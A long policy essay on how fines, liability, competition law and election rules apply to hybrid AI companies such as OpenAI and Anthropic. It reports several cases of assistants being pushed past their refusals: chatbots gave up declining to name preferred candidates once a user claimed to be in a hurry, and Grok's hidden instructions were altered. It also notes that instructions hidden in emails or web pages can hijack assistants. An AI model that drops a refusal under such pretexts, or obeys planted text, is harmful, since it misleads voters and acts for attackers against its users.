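A fine F imposed with probability p deters only if p × F exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. For a developer with a yearly turnover of €30 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is €900 million. If there is a 0.2 chance that the Commission discovers the breach, proves it and imposes the full amount, the expected fine is €180 million.

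Suppose the developer can release a model early by skipping some testing, and the model adds 5% to its turnover. That is €1.5 billion a year, or about €4.1 million a day, so a release 44 days early brings in as much as the expected fine. A release three months early brings in €375 million, and p would have to exceed 0.42 for the expected fine to be larger. These figures are sales, not profits. If half of each euro goes on running the model, the break-even doubles to 88 days.

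The fine is an even weaker deterrent under other assumptions. A careful developer also runs some risk of a fine, say 0.05, so carelessness adds only 0.15 to the probability and €135 million to the expected cost. The Commission calculates the fine on the previous year's turnover, which is half the current figure for a company whose turnover doubles every year. Owners also care more about the value of their shares than about a few months of sales. At OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, a release that raised the share price by a tenth of a percent would be worth $1.25 billion to them.

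The power to restrict a model may deter more. If a fifth of the developer's sales are in the EU, three months off the EU market would cost it €1.5 billion, an expected cost of €300 million at the same probability of 0.2. A restriction would also take away the head start that made the breach worthwhile. The Commission would have to be willing to use this power against American companies, and Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them.

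Private damages have no fixed ceiling. A thousand successful death claims at €5 million each would cost €5 billion, more than five times the maximum fine. But a company can't lose more than it has, so liability does least to deter developers from risking a disaster large enough to bankrupt them. Managers who expect their company to be either dominant or insolvent within a few years may also not worry much about a judgment that would come later.

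### Who pays when a charity owns part of the company

If the Commission fined OpenAI Group €900 million, the Foundation would bear about €234 million through its 26% stake. That is small compared with its holding, which Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion in September. The Foundation would also receive 26% of whatever the company gained by releasing early, so as an owner it faces the same calculation as Microsoft. It differs from Microsoft only if its directors care about harm to the public for its own sake.

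California has also named the Foundation itself as a defendant and wants separate penalties from it. If the court counted a million violations, the Foundation would owe $2.5 billion directly and lose about $650 million more through its stake, together roughly three times the $1 billion in grants it had approved by December. This would move money from a charity meant to benefit humanity to the government, an odd result for an attorney general whose duties include protecting charitable assets. California courts may consider a defendant's wealth and the seriousness of its conduct when they set the amount. Ordering the Foundation to hire staff for its safety committee would do more for the public than a large penalty.

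### Can a foundation or a trust be liable?

Owning or controlling a company does not normally make the owner liable for what the company does. The US Supreme Court set out the main exceptions in *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 pollution case. A parent is liable if it abused the subsidiary's separate legal form or itself took part in the harmful conduct. The court also presumed that directors who serve both companies are acting for the subsidiary when they run its business. That presumption would help shield the OpenAI Foundation from liability, because nine of its directors also serve the company.

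Plaintiffs are therefore trying to show that the Foundation acts on its own account. Tech Justice Law (2025), in an amended complaint for Wisconsin user Jacob Irwin, describes the Foundation as the parent that governs the organization and sets its safety mission. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes nearly the same argument and adds that the Foundation sets its subsidiaries' policies and business objectives. Florida uses this passage to argue that its courts have jurisdiction over the Foundation, which it must establish before the court considers fault.

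The safety committee strengthens the plaintiffs' argument because a body that can halt a release bears more responsibility than a passive owner. The plaintiffs would still need to show that the committee knew of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. If it didn't know, that might protect the Foundation in court, even though it would be a failure of oversight. This kind of liability gives founders a reason to create overseers with little power.

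Anthropic's trust is a much harder target for lawsuits. It chooses directors but does not approve releases or write safety policy, and it has almost no property to pay a judgment with. Managers are more legally exposed than either body because people are liable for wrongs they commit themselves, whatever company they work for. Florida has sued Altman on that basis, alleging that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

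### The mission as evidence of deception

Florida's complaint also quotes OpenAI's mission in the part about misleading marketing. Courts usually dismiss vague boasts that no reasonable customer would rely on as "puffery", and a promise to benefit all of humanity is probably vague enough to qualify. Florida has a better chance with OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", and an even better chance with the company's assurance to parents that teenagers' protections are always on, because a court can check whether they were.

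Most of these claims would also work against an ordinary company. If Google falsely said that it tested its models in isolated environments, Bonta could sue it under the same consumer law. The mission matters more for what a company's internal records can prove than for which claims are available. An email in which a director weighs a launch date against a safety test would be ordinary business at Google, but at OpenAI, whose directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions, it could help show that the company was not governed as it had told the public.

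## Competition law and market concentration

Fines and lawsuits punish an AI company after it has hurt someone. Users can also punish it by leaving, but only if they have alternatives. Competition law is meant to preserve those alternatives. It can also limit how much power investors gain over a hybrid company, whatever the company's charter says.

### Where the market is concentrated

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. Its data center sales were about $194 billion in the year to January 2026, compared with about $17 billion in 2025 for AMD, its nearest conventional rival. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but all four companies rely on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make nearly all of their advanced designs.

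Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing power. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. AWS and Azure have larger shares in Europe, at 30% and 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

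Concentration among the models themselves is harder to judge. OpenAI has by far the most users, but Anthropic now has more revenue, so which company leads the market depends on the measure. Anyone can also download and run competitive Chinese models.

A few companies again control the apps and devices through which people reach AI assistants. About 60% of mobile users in the EU use Google's Android, and Google's assistant, Gemini, has had fuller access to the operating system than rival assistants have. Meta offers its own assistant inside WhatsApp, which it owns.

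### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. The market shares below are invented.

| Company | Share (%) | Share squared | If D and E count as one company |
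|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| B | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| D | 15 | 225 | 625 (D and E together) |
| E | 10 | 100 | |
| Total | 100 | 2,250 | 2,550 |

Combining D and E, which have market shares of 15% and 10%, adds 300 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, twice the product of their shares (2 × 15 × 10). Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a total above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

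The three largest providers in the world's cloud market contribute 1,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The remaining 37% of the market could add at most 473 if no other company is larger than Google Cloud, so the index is between 1,421 and 1,894. It is probably near the bottom of that range because the rest of the market has many small suppliers. In Europe, AWS and Azure alone contribute 1,525 points.

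The market concentration index has two weaknesses when applied to AI. It measures rivalry between companies that sell the same thing, so it misses the power a cloud company has over an AI developer that cannot work without its computers. Using it also requires deciding whether two companies count as one or as separate, and Microsoft and OpenAI do not fit either category.

### Investors who are also suppliers

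Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* describes "circular spending", in which an AI startup takes an investor's money and spends it on that investor's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that promises to spend it all on the cloud company's computers. If the computing costs $6 billion to provide, the cloud company reports $10 billion in sales and a $4 billion profit. It has also spent only $6 billion to get a stake priced at $10 billion. A rival cloud company can't win that business even by offering lower prices.

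The developer gets computing power and the investor takes a real risk, so the arrangement is not a sham. But it makes the investor's sales depend partly on the developer's ability to keep raising money, and it makes the developer's choice of supplier depend on who funds it.

| Investor and developer | Investment | What the developer buys or grants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | More than $13 billion since 2019 | $250 billion of cloud services, a license to its technology until 2032 and a share of revenue until 2030 |
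| Nvidia in OpenAI | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | Large amounts of computing on Nvidia's systems |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 | $100 billion of extra AWS services over eight years |
| Amazon in Anthropic | $8 billion by the end of 2024, and up to $25 billion more announced in April 2026 | More than $100 billion of AWS technology over ten years |
| Google in Anthropic | About $3 billion by early 2025, and up to $40 billion more announced in April 2026 | Cloud services and up to a million of Google's AI chips |
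| Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion, announced November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure computing that runs on Nvidia's chips |

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI is looser than it used to be. Under terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI may serve its products from any cloud, though they normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, now subject to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

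Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier, licensee, creditor and competitor, and the money involved has grown. Microsoft took in about $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI's revenue in its latest quarter was also about $10 billion, so investors' money must have paid for most of its other costs. The press has reported, without confirmation from either company, that OpenAI gives Microsoft 20% of its revenue. If so, that share accounts for about $2 billion of what Microsoft took in, and cloud services for most of the rest. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June.

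The FTC published a staff report on such partnerships in January 2025, after using its power to demand private documents from the companies. It covered Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic, which together came to more than $20 billion at the time. Staff had three main worries:

- The cloud companies might restrict other developers' access to scarce chips and engineers.
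- Spending commitments and technical differences between chips make it hard for a developer to change supplier.
- The investors see confidential information, such as chip plans and customers' usage, that could help their own competing products.

One of the cloud companies received information that it described as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure", which is more than most of the AI companies' official overseers have seen.

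The report was a study that accused no company of wrongdoing, and its scope was too narrow for a full legal analysis. Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, disagreed with part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). Some of its findings are also out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each now buy computing from several suppliers, so no single supplier can hold either company back as easily. But Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in both developers, and they have less reason to want a price war between the two if it would hurt both holdings.

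### Influence without control

Merger control lets an authority review a deal, and if necessary block it, before the companies merge. In many countries it applies only if the buyer gains control or something close to it. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognizes three levels of control, and it can investigate when a company moves up a level.

| Level | What the investor can do | Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 |
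|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the company's commercial policy | Yes, since 2019 |
| De facto control | Determine that policy without a formal majority | No |
| Legal control | Outvote everyone else | No |

The middle row decided the case. The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back with Microsoft's support. It wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influence to control. CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the evidence under three headings:

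- **Money and governance.** Microsoft was the largest investor but could not appoint a director, and its vetoes mostly protected its investment. OpenAI had also raised money elsewhere.
- **Computing.** Microsoft had been the only supplier for years, which let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, it gave up part of that exclusivity.
- **Technology rights.** Microsoft's license and other contract terms gave it some influence over how OpenAI sold its products.

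The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not dictate its policy. It found, for example, that OpenAI had dropped a proposed collaboration in 2023 with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, but had also made a deal with Apple. The companies' accounts changed during the inquiry. OpenAI first denied that Microsoft had any material influence, then told the CMA in September 2024 about Microsoft's leverage over five critical inputs. The published decision omits the details of that leverage.

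The conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, but the way the CMA reached it exposes a gap in the law. Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK and the CMA saw no reason to investigate. The CMA thought this influence had not changed by the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, so it did not investigate then either. It later ran out of time to challenge the original influence, because it normally has to act within four months of a merger becoming public. Microsoft therefore built up the largest stake in the best-known AI company without anyone in the UK deciding whether this harmed competition. The CMA said its decision did not mean that the partnership raised no concerns.

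Anthropic's investors had less difficulty under the same system. In September 2024 the CMA found that it could not review Amazon's investment because Anthropic's UK sales, and the two companies' combined market share, were too small. In November 2024 it found that Google, whose stock was non-voting, had not gained material influence over Anthropic. The CMA did treat Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, a small AI company, as a merger, but cleared it. Hiring a startup's team can therefore attract more formal scrutiny than investing $13 billion in a larger company.

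The features that protect a hybrid's mission from investors also shield those investors from merger control. When a nonprofit or a trust picks the directors, an outside investor can truthfully say that it does not control the board. Non-voting shares and a right to part of the profits support the same argument. Yet an investor can still have great influence as a supplier, as Weiss argues in his ECGI summary, and this influence does not appear in the share register.

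How much this matters depends on what kind of influence the investor has. In 2000, the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop extended the concentration index to partial stakes. Suppose two competitors have market shares a and b, and the first owns a fraction β of the second.

| Relationship | Points added to the index | With a = 15, b = 10, β = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A stake with no influence | β × a × b | 36 |
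| Full merger | 2 × a × b | 300 |
| Full control with only a partial stake | (β + 1/β) × a × b | 661 |

The last row shows more harm than a full merger because an owner that controls a rival but receives only 24% of its profits can send the rival's customers to its own product, keep all the gain and bear only 24% of the loss. A full owner would bear all of the loss. Microsoft owns about 24% of OpenAI, and its Copilot assistant competes with ChatGPT, so the estimated harm could range from small to worse than a merger, depending on how much control Microsoft has over OpenAI. The CMA's "high degree of material influence" lies somewhere between the first row and the last, but the formula does not determine where.

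In the United States, the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of a company's stock if it may substantially lessen competition, even if the buyer doesn't gain control. But buyers of non-voting shares normally don't have to notify the authorities in advance, and a purchase made solely as an investment is exempt. An American authority could therefore challenge more of these deals than the CMA could, but would hear about fewer of them in time.

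### Antitrust cases after the fact

Competition authorities can act against a company that abuses a dominant position even after a deal or policy is in place. A recent case involves AI assistants on WhatsApp. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy that banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp, leaving its own assistant as the only one on the service. In March 2026, Meta let rivals back in for a fee.

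According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and keep it in place during the investigation. The Commission can fine Meta up to 10% of its yearly turnover for disobeying. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years and that the Commission rejected Meta's claim that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out.

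The Commission's temporary order against Meta was only the second it had issued under its 2003 rules. It acted within eight months, which is fast for an antitrust case, but the market for assistants changed a good deal in that time. The order is provisional, so Meta could still win the main case.

Antitrust litigation can take years. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won in 2024. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts, including for Gemini, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The government had earlier asked him to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request before he ruled. Such a sale would have removed one of the main investors in Anthropic, which has a hybrid structure, even though the case was about search engines.

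New EU guidelines may make future cases easier to bring. They treat a company's favoring of its own products as a separate type of abuse, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). A dominant company may also break the law by cutting off access to something it built for outsiders to use, even if they could manage without it. Under the guidelines, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share.

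### Rules set in advance for large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) names certain large platforms as "gatekeepers" and gives them a list of duties, so officials do not have to prove dominance or harm each time. Google has had to comply since March 2024, and in July 2026 the Commission used the Act twice to specify how Google's duties apply to AI.

The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes two decisions. Under the first, Android users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can Gemini, and let it act inside other apps, for instance to book a taxi. This decision covers 11 Android features, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The second requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors, including AI chatbots with a search function, at a fair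 price. Google had offered such data before, but almost nobody took it up, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*.

Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions and has reportedly asked it to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) argues that Google's suspension request is stronger than the earlier one that the court refused from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, because Google cannot take back search data once rivals have it.

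In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that the cloud services AWS and Azure should also be designated as gatekeepers, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their AI tools and partnerships as one reason, because these have become decisive when businesses choose a cloud provider. At the end of November, CNA's sources expected a final decision within weeks. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power.

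| Case | Kind of rule | When the duty or conduct began | When rivals benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp access | Ex post | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Google search data | Ex ante | March 2024 | From January 2027 |
| Android features | Ex ante | March 2024 | From July 2027 |
| AWS and Azure | Ex ante | Not yet designated | Six months after designation |

Here the antitrust order came first, although rules set in advance are supposed to be quicker. Android users will get their choice of assistant more than three years after the duty took effect. Much of the delay comes from having to specify which operating system features "effective" access covers. Google faces no fine under this procedure, though it could be fined later for failing to comply. The European Commission used that power in July, when it fined Google €890 million for favoring its own services in search and restricting app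 developers (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Neither fine concerned AI assistants.

The UK has a similar regime, but the CMA can write rules for a single company after giving it "strategic market status" in a particular activity. It has done so for Google's search business. Under its latest draft rules, the screens that regularly ask Android and Chrome users to choose a search engine would also have to offer qualifying AI assistants, according to Macfarlanes. The draft does not yet bind Google.

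None of these rules depends on legal form. At present they help OpenAI and Anthropic by giving them access to their rivals' platforms. That could change if people start to reach shops, news and public services mainly through ChatGPT. The DMA has no separate category for AI assistants, so the Commission would first have to fit ChatGPT into an existing one, such as search engines.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

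Safety rules can keep challengers out of the market, although the frontier laws in California and New York largely avoid this by reserving their strictest duties for large developers. A more immediate problem is that a platform's owner can decide what counts as safe. An assistant that can read messages and act in other apps is a security risk, since an attacker may hide instructions for it in an email or a web page. Google can therefore make a reasonable case for restricting other companies' assistants on its platforms, but it also has a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk.

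The July decisions are meant to separate the two. Google must open the features but may protect the device, and before sharing search data it may assess whether a particular recipient poses a serious security or privacy risk. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* finds that the final Android measures return to Google some of the control that the April draft would have taken away. Google could use this discretion sensibly or use it to stall. A fair test is whether Gemini has to pass the same checks. An independent security laboratory could run the checks for every assistant, so Google would have no reason to judge its competitors.

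### When rivals cooperate on safety

Safety can also require competitors to work together. If one company pauses and the others do not, the pause may achieve little, so some developers now make their pauses depend on what rivals do. But US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who jointly hold back a product are restricting supply, and their legal risk depends on what they agree to.

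| Form of cooperation | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Sharing details of attacks and security flaws | Low, if the companies leave out prices and product plans |
| Developing common safety tests | Low, if any developer can use them and none controls the results |
| Agreeing not to release a model until it passes a common test | Considerable, since the agreement delays products |
| Agreeing to pause training together | High, since it looks like an agreement to limit output |

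Under US antitrust law, a good motive is a weak defense for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition and an industry could not decide otherwise for itself. The same reasoning would apply to an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down AI development because racing is dangerous. EU law is somewhat more flexible and can exempt an agreement whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers, but the companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they may be wrong.

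Antitrust law still leaves AI companies room for caution. A company that delays a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November, has made no agreement with competitors. Competitors may also jointly ask lawmakers to require everyone to pause, which would not be a private agreement if enacted by statute. This is a good reason to want safety standards in law, and it weakens the excuse that antitrust rules make restraint impossible.

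OpenAI's Charter promises that the company will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. Competition law could make this promise hard to keep. OpenAI can publish it without consulting anyone, but carrying it out would probably require an agreement with the other company, which authorities might treat as a merger or a pact not to compete. The more successful the two companies were, the stronger the objection would be. OpenAI could ask for clearance in advance, but that could take months, and the Charter presents the situation as urgent.

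A charitable purpose does not exempt an organization from antitrust law. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a nonprofit, writes safety codes for boilers. In the 1970s an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of its committees and helped write a letter asking the society about a feature of a new competitor's design. The committee's chairman, who worked for another company, prepared a reply that cast doubt on the design's safety, and the executive's sales staff used it to discourage the competitor's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had not approved the scheme. A joint AI safety body would run the same risk if employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google decided whether a challenger's model was safe, so it would need its own staff and reviewers with no stake in the result.

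## Harms to democracy

Competition law can keep several AI assistants on the market, but it does little to regulate what they tell voters. Campaigns can use chatbots to win votes. The companies that run the assistants decide what a growing number of people learn about politics, and they spend money to influence the laws that will govern them. Researchers have tested persuasion in large experiments, but the evidence on people's dependence on assistants and the companies' political power is less complete.

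### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, a conversation moved them 9.4 points toward the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that a model with every advantage they tested would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start.

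The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be persuasive, while giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point. More claims also brought more errors. About 16% of claims were inaccurate in the average condition and about 30% in the most persuasive ones. The errors seem to be a by-product of the volume of information, because telling a model to make things up made it no more convincing.

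Researchers made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o by adding software that picks its most convincing replies. Rules that bind only the largest developers therefore cannot keep persuasive AI out of campaigns.

In a study published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters around real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved about 10 points. The Americans may have moved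 less because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

AFP's *Studies* (2025) reports that about one in 10 people in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, had switched their vote when researchers asked how they would vote that day. In all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims for right-leaning candidates, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. David Rand, a senior author on both studies, thinks the models were copying a pattern in the online text they learned from.

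The persuasive effects of conversations with AI fade over time. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) found that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up so far, and found that an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months after a conversation. In the same experiments, AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had prepared the issues and could earn cash prizes. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed, so it came from the amount the AI can write.

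### From experiments to elections

These experiments paid people to listen, which campaigns rarely do, and mostly measured opinions rather than actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) found that a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the petition. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by trying to convert opponents.

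Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 suggests that few voters will talk to a campaign's chatbot. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 replied, fewer than one in 100. If one in 25 of them had changed their vote, as in the American experiment, Taylor would have gained about 400 votes. She won easily, and nobody has measured the assistant's effect.

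Voters come to general assistants such as ChatGPT, so these assistants do not have to find an audience. However, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that only 8% of US adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. If 8% of voters consulted assistants that favored the same candidate, and one in 25 of them switched from the opponent, the margin would move by about 0.6 percentage points, which would decide only a very close race. The danger will grow if more people use assistants this way.

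Whether an assistant recommends a candidate depends on how people ask. Before the November midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent set questions through the accounts of 160 volunteers, and ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice (CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026)). Yale researchers let about 2,500 regular chatbot users talk freely. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*. An audit that asks one question at a time can therefore miss recommendations that assistants make in longer conversations.

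Journalists got past refusals just as easily. In a test for NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI first declined to say whom to vote for, then listed preferred candidates after the user claimed to be in a hurry. Only Gemini did not. Many voters want help matching their stated views to a candidate, and newspapers have long offered quizzes that do this, but outsiders cannot check how an assistant made the match.

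### Relying on a few companies for information

A 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, published by the University of Oxford, found that the share of people who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year. Use did not rise in the UK or the United States, according to Press Gazette. Most people still get their news elsewhere, but only 4% of those who ask a chatbot regularly click through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

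The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news (EBU, 2025). Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers, and major factual errors in 20%. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, but their finding about sourcing is easy to check.

Errors about voting can do more direct harm. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. NPR reports that Claude was wrong about one time in three and ChatGPT about one time in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers partly used a programming interface instead of the ordinary website. The researchers said they had compared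 the two and found similar results. Both hybrid companies and Google had published election policies, so neither a mission nor a policy guaranteed correct answers.

Slant is harder to detect than error, and the amounts measured so far are small. The Princeton researchers asked ChatGPT each question with its memory of the user on and with it off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation. A user would not notice a shift that small, and it pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions.

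The same researchers repeated the test about a week after the election, with 167 users and with the questions in the past tense. ChatGPT now named a better candidate in 34 of 616 answers. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) does not establish whether the end of the election or the new wording caused the change in recommendations. Before the vote, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with election officials, and afterward none did. OpenAI may have had good reasons to drop a voting guide once voting was over. But it could remove a source from millions of conversations overnight, and outsiders learned of it only because volunteers had installed software to record ChatGPT's answers.

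A clearer example is xAI's assistant Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the model's hidden instructions and began publishing those instructions. One person with access had apparently changed the assistant's replies to all users.

An obvious political bias may do less damage than a subtle one. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that people are less persuaded by an assistant they think is partisan. A company that wanted influence would therefore do better to slant its answers slightly without disclosing it. It could also choose which causes its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues think this power could let suppliers tilt political contests even if every campaign had the same tools.

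### Political money

AI companies also seek influence through lobbying and campaign money. Meta spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table gives the main sums announced by February 2026.

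| Position on regulation | Group or company | Money | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One light national standard instead of state laws | Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and others |
| Against restrictive state laws | Meta's own political groups | $65 million planned, mainly for state races | Meta |
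| For stronger safety rules | Public First Action | $20 million, toward a goal of $50–75 million | Anthropic |

On these figures, opponents of strict state rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side, and at least two and a half times as much as Public First Action hoped to raise. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate and a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Spending against one legislator can discourage others from proposing similar laws.

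Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025), in *AI at the Brink*, interviewed 49 people from Congress and the AI industry and found that the industry has factions with quite different aims. But when one AI company pays for stricter rules and others pay for lighter ones, voters mostly hear a debate between companies. Anthropic's support for stricter rules also suits its business, since it markets itself as the careful developer.

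The hybrid structure makes little difference here. US tax law bars charities such as the OpenAI Foundation from supporting or opposing candidates, but the ban does not cover the company the Foundation controls or the company's executives. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. If the Foundation objected to OpenAI's lobbying, it could respond only by replacing the company's directors.

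### Rules before an election and penalties after it

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to treating influence on elections as a safety problem. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large". The provider must then assess the service's effects on elections and public debate, reduce the risks, undergo a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine the provider up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

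OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it and had not designated any stand-alone chatbot. Grok came under the Act because it is part of X, a social network the Commission had already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had introduced Grok. Designating ChatGPT would let researchers ask OpenAI for data that the Princeton team had to collect from volunteers, though OpenAI would still choose and pay its auditor.

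Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to carry a label naming their sponsor and have barred advertisers from using sensitive personal data, such as religion or political opinions, to target the ads. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply. The rules don't cover a slanted answer from an AI assistant unless somebody pays for it or a campaign provides it.

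Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious, and to label deepfakes. Labels help people know what they are reading, but they are a weak defense against persuasion, since AI persuaded participants in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments even though they knew it would try. The Act also classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. This category would probably include a campaign assistant like Wisconsin's but not ChatGPT, which has no such stated purpose. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

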